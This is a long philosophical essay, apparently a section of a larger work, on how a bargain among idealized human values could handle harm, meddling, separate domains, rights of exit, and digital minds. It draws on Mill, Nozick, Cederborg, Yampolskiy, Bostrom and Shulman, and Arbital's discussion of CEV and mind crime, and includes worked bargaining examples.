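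The encyclopedia entry *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that harm, for Mill, means setting back important interests in which people have rights. Offence is usually minor and brief, and he mostly opposed regulating it. Consent also matters, so a boxer who freely risked a broken nose cannot complain if he gets one. Mill let society prohibit public indecency as an offence against others, but according to the entry, this exception "threatens to swallow the rule".

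The philosopher Joel Feinberg, who developed Mill's approach in the 1980s, allowed some regulation of offence. He began with nuisances, which cause brief unpleasant sensations or states of mind. A foul smell from Tomas's land would be a nuisance even if it injured nobody. Miriam's objection to the simulator is different because she cannot see, hear or smell it and would object just as much from another valley.

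People can also wrong someone without harming them. Suppose Tomas lets himself into Miriam's house while she is away, naps in her bed and leaves everything as he found it. Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, argues that the harm principle fails to account for familiar wrongs such as harmless trespass. He would replace it with a "sovereignty principle", based on each person's independence within a sphere that they alone control. Under this principle, Tomas wrongs Miriam even if the nap leaves her no worse off. But applying it requires first settling which houses, bodies and land belong to whom, and the parties to a bargain over the whole future may not agree on that.

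### Formal versions

A harm test is one way to avoid Sen's conflict between personal choice and unanimous preference. Saari and Petron, in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, let a person decide a matter only if the choice imposes no *strong negative externality* on anyone else. A choice imposes one if another person prefers the rejected option and ranks at least one other option between it and the chosen one. They prove that rights limited by this test never combine with unanimous preferences to form a cycle.

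In the example of the single book, Prude would choose "nobody reads it" over "Prude reads it". Lewd ranks "Prude reads it" first, "Lewd reads it" second and "nobody reads it" last, so Prude loses his right. Lewd would choose "Lewd reads it" over "nobody reads it", but Prude ranks "nobody reads it" first and "Lewd reads it" last, so Lewd loses his right as well. The rule also resolves the three-person example that Blau's definition of meddling missed, because each person's choice imposes a strong externality on both of the others.

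Saari and Petron show that in every such cycle, each person suffers at least one strong negative externality. They read Sen's theorem as describing a dysfunctional society in which everyone imposes on everyone else, and they suggest paying more attention to the victims' rights. They compare this to a law against loud music that the authorities enforce only if someone complains.

But Prude is a victim of Lewd's reading only because he ranks it last. The reasons for a ranking don't affect the test, so distaste counts as much as injury. The result also depends on which other options exist. If Miriam ranks "Tomas stays out of the simulator" immediately above "Tomas uses it", her objection counts as weak. Adding the option "Tomas uses it only on Sundays", which she ranks between the other two, makes her objection count as strong, although her feelings have not changed.

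Saari and Petron also consider repeated choices, where people could enforce restraint themselves by retaliating against anyone who imposed on others. Whether that works depends on how much people care about later rounds, and a single bargain over the whole future has no later rounds.

*The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference* (Mariotti and Veneziani, 2017) starts from another of Mill's ideas, that society should not penalize a person after a change that affects nobody else. *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle* (Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani, 2013) states the axiom, called *Non-Interference*, in terms of welfare. Suppose society strictly prefers plan A to plan B. Then one person's welfare falls under both plans, or rises under both, while everyone else's stays the same. If that person strictly prefers A after the change, society may not switch to strictly preferring B.

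Ordinary methods easily break this rule. Suppose Tomas and Miriam would each score 0 without a deal, and Tomas then falls ill, which does not harm Miriam.

| | Tomas | Miriam | Total | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, before the illness | 10 | 4 | 14 | 40 |
| Plan B, before the illness | 5 | 7 | 12 | 35 |
| Plan A, after the illness | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Plan B, after the illness | 2 | 7 | 9 | 14 |

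Tomas prefers A throughout. Both the total and the Nash product are higher under A while he is well, but higher under B once he is ill. With that bad luck, he also loses the plan he wanted.

Mariotti and Veneziani's main result is that every rule satisfying both unanimity and full Non-Interference is a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always decide. A fair rule must therefore sometimes overrule people even when a change affected only them. In *On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements*, Mariotti and Veneziani (2013) found that some restricted versions of Non-Interference are compatible with standard ways of ranking outcomes.

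Lombardi and colleagues restrict the axiom to losses. Together with standard conditions of efficiency and equal treatment, this *Weak Harm Principle* leads to ranking outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person. In the example, this ranking puts B above A before the illness, because the lowest welfare is 5 in B and 4 in A. After the illness, it puts A above B, because the lowest welfare is 3 in A and 2 in B. The axiom allows this switch because it is in Tomas's favour. If he recovered, the ranking would switch back to B against his wishes, which would violate the full axiom but not the weak one.

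A principle about leaving people alone therefore favours the worst off, which Lombardi and colleagues find surprising. But the principle does not identify meddling. Non-Interference applies only when nobody else's welfare changes. If Miriam's welfare includes the satisfaction of all her preferences, it falls whenever Tomas enters the simulator, so Non-Interference no longer protects him.

### Cederborg's rule

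Cederborg's consent rule tests preferences, whereas Mill's principle tests conduct. Cederborg explains the rule from the perspective of Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence over the AI. A preference about Steve counts only if it is concern for his well-being or if he would approve of the AI taking it into account.

One reader suggested two simpler protections. People could ask the AI to erase all knowledge of them from other minds, and nobody would have to exist in an outcome without consenting to be there. Cederborg replied that the fanatics in his thought experiment want the AI to punish all heretics, so forgetting a particular heretic would not change what the fanatics want. His rule therefore has to cover general preferences that apply to Steve as well as those that single him out.

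The rule is one way to meet Cederborg's wider demand that each person have meaningful influence over which preferences about them an AI adopts. Without such influence, he argues, Steve has no particular reason to expect that the AI will want to help him rather than hurt him. The argument is meant to apply whether Steve is selfish or cares only about others, because a very capable AI that wanted to hurt him could attack whatever he cares about. Everyone could have the same influence without contradiction, so Steve would not be asking for a privilege.

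Cederborg considers this influence necessary but far from sufficient, and he thinks no version of CEV for humanity as a whole provides it. He grants that someone who mainly wants to hurt others might reasonably oppose it. He also concedes that it will often be unclear whether a proposal meets the condition, so its main use is to reject proposals that clearly fail it.

Much depends on how much influence counts as "meaningful". One vote among 8 billion would give Steve almost none. A veto would give him a great deal, but a torturer could use the same veto to block other people's wish that somebody stop him. Lack of influence also doesn't necessarily put someone in danger. A small child has little control over what her parents want for her, but she can usually expect them to want her to be well. A fixed ban on torture would also protect Steve without requiring his approval. Cederborg's case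 is stronger if nobody can predict what billions of idealized people would want, because Steve could then rely only on other people's goodwill.

The rule also misses harm that comes from indifference. Tomas might drain the river to cool his simulator without thinking about Steve, who lives downstream. Tomas has no preference about Steve, so the rule removes nothing. Mill's principle would apply, because it depends on what happens to Steve's water.

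### The tests applied to the same cases

Cederborg's two animal-rights activists are Todd, who only wants animals not to suffer, and Jeff, who wants to punish informed meat-eaters. The table compares how the harm principle and Cederborg's rule treat their wishes and four other wishes.

| Preference | Harm principle | Cederborg's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody should stop a man from torturing a captive | Counts | Counts as concern for the captive |
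| Nobody should perform a certain harmless ritual, even in private | Does not count | Does not count unless the worshippers approve |
| An unbeliever should convert, even against his will, to save his soul | Does not count | Depends on whose idea of well-being the AI uses |
| A child should grow up in her parents' religion | Depends on whether the upbringing harms her | Depends on the AI's idea of her well-being and on whose approval it seeks |
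| Todd: animals should not suffer | Counts if animals are among the "others" | Counts, if it is about the animals and not the farmers |
| Jeff: people who knowingly eat meat should suffer | Counts only if the punishment prevents harm | Does not count unless the meat-eaters approve |

Saari and Petron's rule would let any objector, whatever their motive, override the person concerned by ranking another option in the right place.

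Even in the torture case, the wish to stop the torturer is about him as well as his captive, and he does not approve of it. So Cederborg's rule gives the right answer only if the AI treats restraining him as a means of protecting the captive. People who oppose the ritual could ask for the same treatment by saying that it will flood the whole valley. Extrapolation should remove that fear if it is mistaken. If they simply find the ritual disgusting, both tests exclude their objection.

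Extrapolation also settles part of the dispute about the soul. If unbelievers really went to hell, a fully informed unbeliever would presumably want to be saved, and if there were no hell, a fully informed rescuer would stop worrying about it. They could still disagree about whether a contented life without worship is bad for the person who lives it. A rescuer who thinks it is bad is sincerely concerned for the other's well-being, so he passes Cederborg's test by his own standards. Mill would exclude him anyway, because in Mill's view a person's own moral good does not justify force.

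Mill wanted the harm principle to apply within families, but he did not extend its protection against paternalism to children whose judgment is still immature. The AI could ask whether the child, once grown, would approve of her upbringing. But her answer would depend on the choice it was supposed to judge, because she might be grateful for the religion if she had grown up in it and appalled by it if she had not.

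Todd and Jeff would support the same ban on cruel farms. Once the farms had closed, Todd would ask nothing more of meat-eaters, but Jeff would still want them to suffer. An AI with a good model of people could test for this difference by working out what someone would still demand if the harm they complained of were certain not to happen. The test would expose a wish to punish that looks like a wish to protect. It would not settle Miriam's case, because she considers the simulated life itself the harm, and that harm could not be removed while Tomas stayed inside.

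### Harm compared with what?

To say that an act harms somebody is to say that it leaves them worse off than some baseline. If *b* is a person's welfare at the baseline and *w* is their welfare after the act, the simplest measure of harm is

max(0, *b* − *w*).

Suppose Ines has 4 units of water a day. A new reservoir would allow an equal split that gave her 8, but Tomas proposes a plan that gives her 6. The plan does not harm her if harm is measured from what she has now, since she gains 2 units, but it harms her by 2 if harm is measured from the equal split.

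*Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of someone who could easily save a drowning child but does nothing. The child would have drowned even if the bystander had never been there, so by that comparison the bystander did no harm. The child is worse off than if the law required a rescue, but using that baseline assumes the rule that the harm principle was supposed to justify. That baseline would also make every failure to help a harm, including a failure to give a stranger all one's savings.

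The entry answers this problem by distinguishing two principles. One permits restricting people only to prevent them from harming others, while the other permits restricting them to prevent harm to others from any cause. The second would support a duty to rescue the child, but it would also permit far more interference, since people could demand each other's help against every misfortune. Edwards points out in *Harm Principles* that the literature contains many such principles and that many objections apply only to some of them.

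*No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (2021) defines the no-harm principle relative to a baseline. A player may take any action that does not eventually leave other players worse off than at this reference point. The reference point works much like the disagreement point in bargaining and can be abused in a similar way. If it includes the miserable animals that Tomas threatens to keep, then keeping half of them counts as harming nobody.

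The measure of welfare is as much of a problem for a harm test as the baseline. If a person's welfare includes everything they want, a ban on harm forbids any change that leaves even one person worse off by their own standards. Cederborg's Bob, who would rather have no powerful AI than one that spares heretics, could then call the heretics' escape from punishment a harm to himself. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) attributes to Mill the view that his principle allows every Pareto improvement and some other changes. Those other changes must make somebody worse off in a way that does not count as harm, as when a private ritual upsets the neighbours. The harm principle gives people more freedom than a unanimity rule only if it ignores some of the things that others care about.

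### When paternalism passes as concern

Mill gave two explicit reasons against forcing people to do what is good for them. Rulers abuse such power, and even well-meaning rulers judge a person's good less reliably than the person does. *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that neither reason counts against paternalism that actually benefits the person. An AI that could work out people's idealized values might judge their good better than they do, which would considerably weaken the second reason.

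According to the entry, Mill's view of happiness provides a stronger argument. If making responsible choices is itself a large part of a good life, it is very hard to benefit people by taking their choices away. But the parties may reject this theory of welfare. Someone who thinks obedience to God matters more than choice has no reason to accept it as a neutral test of concern.

The AI could instead measure each person's well-being by that person's own standards. It would then have to choose between the standards Tomas has now and those he would have after reflection. Cederborg's second condition, that Steve "would approve", is ambiguous in the same way. If an idealized Tomas would be glad to have been pulled out of the simulator, then Miriam's wish passes both conditions, although the actual Tomas would resist. If only his present approval counts, the rule blocks Miriam's wish, but it also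 blocks intervention by anyone who knows that he is making a mistake he would regret.

Mill made an exception to his ban on paternalism. He would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all future freedom. Suppose Tomas wanted the AI to remove his ability to leave the simulator. Mill's reasoning would let Miriam insist that the exit stay open, but not that Tomas use it. A rule for the bargain could likewise count paternalistic preferences only where they preserve people's later choices. Miriam would get little from such a rule, since she thinks an open exit does Tomas no good if he never uses it.

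## Can the future be divided into domains that each party rules alone?

Miriam and Tomas may never agree on whether his simulator harms him, but they could live under different rules in different places. Suppose each receives a *domain*, a share of the future's resources that one party controls alone. Tomas could then allow simulators in his domain while Miriam bans them in hers, and nobody would have to decide whether her disapproval is concern or meddling. Separate shares came up earlier as a possible disagreement point, but several writers propose them as the final arrangement.

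### From communities to galaxies

Nozick begins the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by supposing that anyone can create a world by imagining it. Its inhabitants can also imagine worlds and move to them, so the only worlds that last are those nobody wants to leave. He thought the nearest real equivalent was a society of many communities that people can found, shape and leave, and can enter if the members admit them. He called this a framework for utopias, in which "no one can impose his own utopian vision upon others".

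The communities may be much stricter than the framework. A community may limit which books circulate, or make its members share everything equally, because they accepted those terms when they joined. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) gives the example of the Amish, who choose to live without electricity although most outsiders think electricity improves their lives.

Nozick argued that people differ too much for one community to suit them all. Even if one did, he thought people would find it more reliably by living in many communities and abandoning the bad ones than by designing it in advance. He added that simulating the communities on a computer would not be enough. An AI that works out idealized values relies on the kind of prediction he distrusted, so anyone who shares his doubt has a reason to let people keep moving between communities after the bargain.

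*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes giving each person a simulated universe that adjusts to their idealized values. The proposal assumes that an AI can learn what each individual wants, but it avoids the harder task of merging what different people want. Inside, a person could be a king, a slave or a villain, and could undo actions they regretted. The other inhabitants could lack consciousness. People could also share a universe by agreeing on common values, but it would fit each of them less closely, so they would have the option of a "divorce". Yampolskiy thinks people should probably forget that they are in a simulation. Miriam considers this kind of life unworthy of a human being, but she would have to live it to get a world in perfect order.

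The 2025 essay *Stratified Utopia* divides the universe between kinds of values instead of between people. Its author has ordinary values, such as raising children and going to parties, and unusual ones, such as maximizing total well-being. As in the earlier example of a deal over the Milky Way, the resources near Earth go to the ordinary values and the distant galaxies go to the unusual ones. People on Earth would still drive cars and hold jobs, but there would be no extreme poverty or factory farming. Farther out, people would live much longer, and beyond that there would be machine bodies and simulated worlds. The most distant matter would be arranged to maximize some moral quantity, and might contain no minds.

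The author prefers dividing the future by space rather than by time. If ordinary values governed the first million years and unusual values governed everything afterwards, somebody would eventually have to tell the people of Earth that their allotted time had ended.

The essay puts the likelihood of such an outcome at about 5%, by multiplying rough probabilities for four premises.

| Premise | Probability | A reason for doubt |
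|---|---|---|
| Resources go to whichever values care about them most | 75% | Humanity might die out before anyone divides anything |
| Ordinary and unusual values have similar influence at that time | 50% | One set of values, or an AI with alien goals, might dominate |
| The two still want different resources | 45% | Ordinary people might come to want galaxies too |
| The division lasts | 30% | Attack might be easier than defence |

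The author calls the multiplication naive and says more thought could easily change the figures. One reader complained that the author started with an appealing future and worked backwards to arguments for it, which the author largely accepted. The same reader expected a real war over values to end with one winner taking everything. The 5% is best read as one person's guess about an outcome that several separate failures could prevent.

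The weakest premise of a bargain among idealized values may be that the parties still want different things. Reflection could persuade people that a happy life matters equally wherever it is, so Earth would lose its special place in their values. The essay suggests that people would resist such changes to some ordinary values, since someone who wants to protect their family would reject any reflection that weakened that wish. But the author admits that if idealized people would want the galaxies, giving them only Earth would go against CEV.

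Status could also cause conflict, because someone might claim galaxies to outrank the neighbours. The author answers that people compete over expensive things rather than large ones, and that the scarce land near Earth would be expensive. The parties would also have reason to agree not to race for status, since a race would use up resources and leave the rankings unchanged.

### What specialization gains, and how a preference can cancel it

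*Stratified Utopia* uses the following numbers to show why opposite tastes make division so attractive. Suppose Miriam values all the near resources at 100 and all the far ones at 1, while Tomas values them the other way round. If they split both kinds equally, each scores 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If Miriam takes all the near resources and Tomas takes all the far ones, each scores 100. With the equal split as the disagreement point, each gains 49.5, and this division is the Nash solution.

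In that example, neither party cares what happens on the other side of the border. Now suppose that Tomas would fill his far resources with simulated pleasure, and that Miriam would lose *k* points if he used all of them this way. If he used half, she would lose half of *k*. The effect on her takes three steps to work out:

1. Under the equal split, Tomas uses half of the far resources, so Miriam scores 50.5 − 0.5*k*.
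2. Under full specialization he uses all of them, so she scores 100 − *k*.
3. Her gain from specializing is the difference, 49.5 − 0.5*k*, which is zero when *k* = 99.

At *k* = 99, she therefore has no reason to accept full specialization, but a smaller concession can still help them both. If she keeps all the near resources and Tomas uses a share *y* of the far ones, her gain over the equal split is 100 − 100*y* and his is 100*y* − 50.5. The Nash solution maximizes

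(100 − 100*y*) × (100*y* − 50.5).

The product is zero at *y* = 0.505 and at *y* = 1, and peaks halfway between, at about 0.75. Tomas gets roughly three quarters of the far resources instead of all of them, and each party gains 24.75.

| *k* | Miriam's gain from full specialization | Tomas's share of the far resources under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5 | 100% |
| 49 | 25 | 100% |
| 99 | 0 | 75% |
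| 499 | −200 | 55% |

A mild dislike does not change the division, because Miriam still gains enough from having the near resources to herself. Once *k* passes about 49, she starts to win far resources as well. At *k* = 99, she takes a quarter of them, which is worth about 0.25 points to her as territory and about 25 to Tomas. She wants it mainly so that he cannot use it. As with Tomas's envy when they divided the field, a sincere preference about the other party wins her a larger share.

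A designer could refuse to count *k* and give Tomas all the far resources. At *k* = 150, Miriam would then be 25.5 points worse off by her own standards than under the equal split. The division would no longer be a Pareto improvement, and the designer would need an argument for ignoring her preference. Dividing the future into domains removes the need for that argument only if *k* is small.

### What can cross a border?

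Parties can affect one another across a border, or care about what lies beyond it, in several ways. The barrier determines which of these a designer can stop.

| What crosses the border | Walls | Distance | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical effects, such as pollution or an attack | Can stop them if they are strong enough | Weakens or delays most of them | Does not help, since harm needs no witness |
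| Information, such as broadcasts and arguments | Filters can block it | Delays it | Works if nobody sends or reveals anything |
| Movement of people | Can stop it, but also traps people | Makes it slow and costly | Discourages it, since people rarely seek places they have not heard of |
| Competition for one site or object | Can only protect whoever holds it | Does not help | Does not help people who know what they want |
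| Dislike of a way of life's mere existence | Do not help | Helps only if the dislike fades with distance | Hides the fact without changing it |

Distance once did much to keep societies separate. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) gives the examples of Tibetan Buddhism in the Himalayas and the people of North Sentinel Island, whom mountains and sea protected from outside influence. Modern communication ended most such isolation on Earth, but settlements in distant galaxies might be isolated again, because nothing travels faster than light.

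Filters could replace distance, but they have drawbacks. In a passage included in Ramsahoye's article, Aaron Aggarwal describes what he calls the symmetry problem: a community that shuts out foreign ideas to protect its culture also traps its members and cuts itself off from moral learning, but if it opens its borders, a more persuasive or aggressive culture may take it over. A good arrangement would need defences that stop some influences and admit others, and Aggarwal considers it an open question whether anyone can build them.

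*Stratified Utopia* would use "firewalls" to keep people near Earth from learning about the stranger domains farther out. The firewalls would protect them from interference and help them find meaning in ordinary life, which might seem trivial beside galaxy-scale projects. Secrecy could spare Miriam distress, but Tomas would still be in his simulator. It would help even less in a bargain among idealized values, because an idealized Miriam would by definition know about the simulator. Yampolskiy's forgetful universes have the same weakness. Miriam could live happily beside a simulated Tomas who tends an orchard, but the idealized Miriam who bargained for her would know that the real Tomas was still in his simulator.

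Separate domains also don't help when two parties want the same specific thing. Miriam and Tomas could divide the whole galaxy and still quarrel over the hill where her ancestors are buried, as religious communities quarrel over holy places.

Dislike of a distant way of life remains the hardest case. Nozick addressed it by distinguishing small, face-to-face communities from nations. Members of a small community cannot avoid seeing what offends them, and it affects how they live, whereas people in a nation need not meet the nonconformists they know exist. He wrote that this knowledge may make someone very unhappy but neither harms them nor violates their rights. He was less sure about shared spaces, and left open whether a village majority could ban nudity on the public streets and, if so, why it could not also ban couples of different races from holding hands there.

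His view is a moral judgment about which complaints deserve an answer, and Miriam's *k* could be 99 whether or not he is right. He acknowledged that some people would reject his framework because of their preferences about how others live. He distinguished *existential* utopians, who want their own kind of community to exist but don't need everyone to join it, from *missionary* utopians, who hope to persuade everyone to join, and *imperialistic* utopians, who would force everyone to join. He thought that the first two groups could support the framework, and that imperialistic utopians would oppose it as long as anybody disagreed with them.

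Yampolskiy makes a similar exception, arguing that personal universes are better for every possible agent except those who want other people's values served less well. A bargain among everyone alive might include many such agents, and nobody has measured how strongly people would object to a way of life in another galaxy. If most people's objections weaken quickly with distance, separate domains could settle many disputes, though the same objections might still force people apart on Earth. A reader of *Stratified Utopia* asked whether someone who wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth. The author thought this plausible, unless people with ordinary values did not mind having immortal neighbours.

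### When each ideal world is terrible to the other

Another reader of *Stratified Utopia* concluded that no compromise was possible between someone who sees nature as a pit of suffering and someone who thinks a life managed by AI would be torture for everyone involved. The author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about suffering everywhere, so they have far more at stake in distant galaxies than on Earth. The author had no answer for a party that cared only that no suffering exist on Earth, but thought such parties were rare.

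Suppose that each side gains 100 from building its ideal world and loses *k* from the other's.

| | *k* = 40 | *k* = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Both build | 60 each | −50 each |
| Only one builds | 100 for the builder, −40 for the other | 100 for the builder, −150 for the other |
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each |

At *k* = 40, separate domains work well even though each side dislikes what the other does. At *k* = 150, both would be better off if neither built anything, but each still gains 100 by building, whatever the other does. So if each party rules its domain alone, both build and end up at −50. This is another prisoner's dilemma, like the one Prude and Lewd faced with two copies of the book.

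The two sides can therefore compromise, but only by giving up some control over their own domains. They could agree to leave the resources idle, or to build less extreme worlds that the other side finds easier to accept. Strict sovereignty would rule out both such deals and joint spending on moral public goods.

### Who enforces the borders?

If hostile parties divide the future into domains, someone has to enforce the borders. Nozick gave this task to a central authority that would prevent communities from invading one another, settle disputes they could not settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave. He said he had nothing special to add about how to control an authority strong enough to do this. Yampolskiy considers using a superintelligent AI as an "operating system" for the physical world, which would allocate resources among simulated universes. He expects the physical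 world to become easier to secure once most people, with their complex preferences, have moved into simulations. But he warns that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world, and he leaves security to future work.

The guard's powers affect everyone, so the parties must still decide on them together. Miriam might say that broadcasting advertisements for simulators into her domain is an invasion, while Tomas might say that jamming the broadcast is censorship. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay, point out that under majority rule, a majority could ban things it doesn't much value but a minority values highly. A majority that wrote the guard's rules could impose such bans in the name of border security.

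Expansionist parties are a particular danger. Ramsahoye suggests that some might accept a domain because it is better than nothing, but that they might also be pretending to accept it while they wait for a chance to attack. Containing them is feasible only if defence is easier than attack. Ramsahoye concludes that if attack is easier, the others would have to exclude expansionist parties from the arrangement or even eliminate them. The guard would then no longer be neutral between ways of life.

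Scott Alexander gives the guard a much smaller role in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a thought experiment about a world of small, diverse nations. As *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes it, a global institution called UniGov may override these nations only to ensure that everyone can leave. This narrow mandate gives the parties less to fight over, but much then depends on whether people can actually use their right to leave.

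### Leaving, growing up and being created

Someone who wants to leave a domain needs somewhere to go. Existing states own nearly all the land on Earth, so Ramsahoye argues that a true right of exit includes a way to found new communities. In a bargain over the whole future, the parties could set aside resources for this before they divide the rest.

Nozick saw that leaving a community is much harder than not joining it, because a person may have spent decades making friends and building a life there before it changes. He suggested that members could protect themselves with a contract entitling them to compensation for such changes, which they could spend on moving away. He was more troubled by cases where a community has paid for someone's education on the understanding that they would stay and use it there, or where someone is leaving a family behind or escaping punishment for a crime. He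 expected the rules for such cases to be complicated and did not try to write them.

Nozick believed that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, which Mill would have forbidden. A domain that nobody could leave might therefore arise by consent. But Nozick also held that people may make some choices for themselves but not for others, so the founders' consent would not bind their children.

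To leave a community, people also need to know about the alternatives. Nozick wanted children to learn somehow what other ways of life exist, but he recognized that parents might not want them to hear about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. The blog post *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* compares two remedies. The state could require every community to provide a basic education, or children who had not received one could sue their parents or community leaders once they grew up. The post argues for lawsuits, because courts can consider each child's circumstances and the state gains no power over what schools teach. It also predicts that communities will teach useful skills because they need to trade with outsiders.

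Lawsuits would help least the children who most need them, those who grow up without hearing of other ways of life. Such a child might never learn that she had a claim, and winning damages as an adult would not give her back her childhood. A domain rich enough to need no trade would also lose the incentive to teach skills that outsiders value, and many domains might be that rich with advanced AI. Requiring that every child learn about the alternatives would better protect their ability to leave, but it would override what some parents want most for their children.

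The firewalls in *Stratified Utopia* would put adults in the same position, because people cannot choose to move to a domain they do not suspect exists. The proposal would compensate by moving people to a more advanced domain when they die, if they would approve on reflection. This would replace a person's own choice with an AI's prediction of it, and would do nothing for people while they are alive.

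The right of exit can be useless if a world's creator designs its inhabitants to want to stay. In his thought experiment about imagined worlds, Nozick noticed that someone could imagine slaves who most wanted to live in their creator's world and so would never leave for another. He therefore added a rule that a creator may not design people in ways he knows will make them want his world most. He limited the rule to what the creator knows, reasoning that nobody can exploit a result he does not foresee.

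The rule is much harder to apply to a very capable AI, which could foresee the wishes of almost any mind it made. The rule would forbid the AI to create anyone it expected to like their home best, including people with excellent lives. Without the rule, a ruler could fill their domain with willing servants. Ramsahoye warns of states that manufacture members whose values already match their own, and Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought note that designers could make digital minds that never complain about their servitude and even enjoy it. UniGov would find nobody in such a domain who wanted to leave. Yampolskiy's personal universes avoid the problem if their other characters are not conscious. If the AI mistook conscious characters for unconscious ones, a villain's universe would be full of real victims who could not leave.

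## What happens to minds suffering inside another party's domain?

If a villain's private universe could hold real victims, people outside it may want to stop him. A bargain may not satisfy this protective concern, because most of the other parties might not share it and the victims might have no say.

### The "selfish bastards" problem

Yudkowsky discusses such a case on Arbital under the name "selfish bastards". Fred pays Grace to build an AI that will carry out CEV, giving everyone's extrapolated wishes equal weight, and Evelyn decides not to oppose the project. Suppose 90% of people, after faultless extrapolation, want a world in which they have rights themselves but may create artificial people and hurt them. Fred, Grace and Evelyn are in the minority who find that world horrifying.

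They could still have reasons to let the majority decide. Yudkowsky considers four and argues that each fails in this case:

- *Fairness.* Deferring would be fair to the 90%, but not to the artificial people they would hurt.
- *Keeping supporters.* The 90% never supported the project or even permitted it, so it has no support from them to lose or betray.
- *Deferring to better judgment.* By the minority's own idealized values, the majority's verdict isn't wiser than theirs.
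- *Relying on a parliament.* A minority in the parliamentary model can spend its influence on the issue it cares about most. But these 90% would enjoy being "God-Emperors" so much that they would outbid even a strong objection.

A parliament can protect victims from people who are indifferent to them, but not from a large majority who badly want to own them. On the same page, Yudkowsky doubts that most people would get much out of hurting animals once superintelligent AI existed, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

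The appeal to fairness is also awkward for CEV, because it seems odd for the procedure to leave out artificial people if fairness to them can justify overriding 90% of humanity. Yudkowsky's remedy is the three-stage check, which lets the project's idealized contributors reject the result. The victims would then depend on the contributors being among those who object.

### Why the victims may have no seat

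Since CEV extrapolates only people who are already alive, it leaves out artificial people created later. One reason Arbital gives for leaving out animals is that they can't protest or withdraw their political support. Babies can't either, but Arbital includes them, partly because they will be present in the future, which would also be true of artificial people.

Victims who can't protest have usually fared badly. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that groups who suffered discrimination won much of their progress through persuasion, protest and strikes, which chickens can't use. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) see a similar problem with any scheme that weights people's preferences by their bargaining power. They argue that such a scheme comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'" and offers no guidance to parties who want to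 help the vulnerable regardless of how much power the vulnerable have.

Giving every new mind a seat would cause a different problem, because software is easy to copy. Tomas could fill a computer with a million minds who share his opinions and outvote the whole valley. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote. One possible rule from the 2020 paper is that people who copy themselves must share their vote with the copies. If the same rule covered all the minds a person made, Tomas would gain no influence by making a million of them. But if those minds were his victims, each would have about a millionth of a vote to use against him.

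A creator can also choose what new minds want. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist. Tomas could also make servants who want only to serve him. Shulman and Bostrom don't treat all such design as wrong. A programmer has to give an AI some preferences, and a digital mind need not have hidden inclinations that conflict with the designed ones, as a genetically engineered child might.

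But if Tomas designed his servants to agree, their agreement is weak evidence that he treats them well. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect even AIs as capable as a human adult, because a creator might engineer the consent, or one unusually compliant mind might copy itself into an enormous underclass. They therefore advise against creating minds that will probably lead miserable lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

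### Mind crime

Victims could also arise without anybody wanting them. *Mind crime* is Bostrom's term for moral harm that occurs inside an AI's own thinking, for instance because its computations contain conscious beings who suffer. Arbital's *Mindcrime* describes four ways this could happen:

- To predict what a human will do, the AI builds a model so detailed that the model is itself a person.
- The AI imagines alien civilizations in similar detail, perhaps because it suspects that one of them is simulating it.
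- The most efficient design for some part of the AI, such as the part that allocates memory, turns out to be conscious.
- While planning improvements to itself, the AI runs and deletes many conscious versions of what it might become.

There could be more victims than living people, because the AI might consider many possible versions of each person. The suffering might also last a long time from the victims' perspective. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. At a thousand times human speed, a victim would experience a week of torment as about 19 years.

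Bargaining among idealized values could create victims in this way before anyone had agreed to anything. To work out what Miriam would want after centuries of reflection, the AI might have to model her closely enough to create another Miriam. Yudkowsky sees a chicken-and-egg problem, since the AI may be unable to learn which thoughts are mind crimes without committing many of them. Christiano was less worried, arguing in a comment on Arbital that an AI with even a primitive understanding of a person's views would know that they would object to a literal simulation of themselves, and that it could ask people about marginal cases. Yudkowsky answered that predicting a person's views on such deep questions is very hard, and that an AI might end up simulating trillions of people in the attempt.

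### Who pays to prevent the suffering?

Suppose Tomas enjoys staging battles in his domain. He gains 2 if the soldiers are conscious and really suffer, and 1.9 if actors play the parts. Bostrom and Shulman would accept such actors if the actors were well off and their performances didn't create inner characters who suffered. Miriam has her own domain, but she loses 50 if the soldiers in Tomas's really suffer. Suppose also that Tomas and Miriam can compensate each other with something they value equally.

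If Tomas has the right to use conscious soldiers, Miriam must pay him at least 0.1 to use actors instead. If she pays *p*, he gains *p* − 0.1 and she gains 50 − *p*. The product of these gains is largest when *p* is halfway between 0.1 and 50, so the Nash solution sets the price at 25.05. If a rule forbids conscious soldiers, Tomas would have to offer Miriam at least 50 for permission that is worth only 0.1 to him, so he uses actors and loses 0.1.

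| | Tomas may use conscious soldiers | A rule forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Without a deal | Tomas 2, Miriam −50 | Tomas 1.9, Miriam 0 |
| With the Nash solution | Tomas 26.95, Miriam −25.05 | No deal: Tomas 1.9, Miriam 0 |

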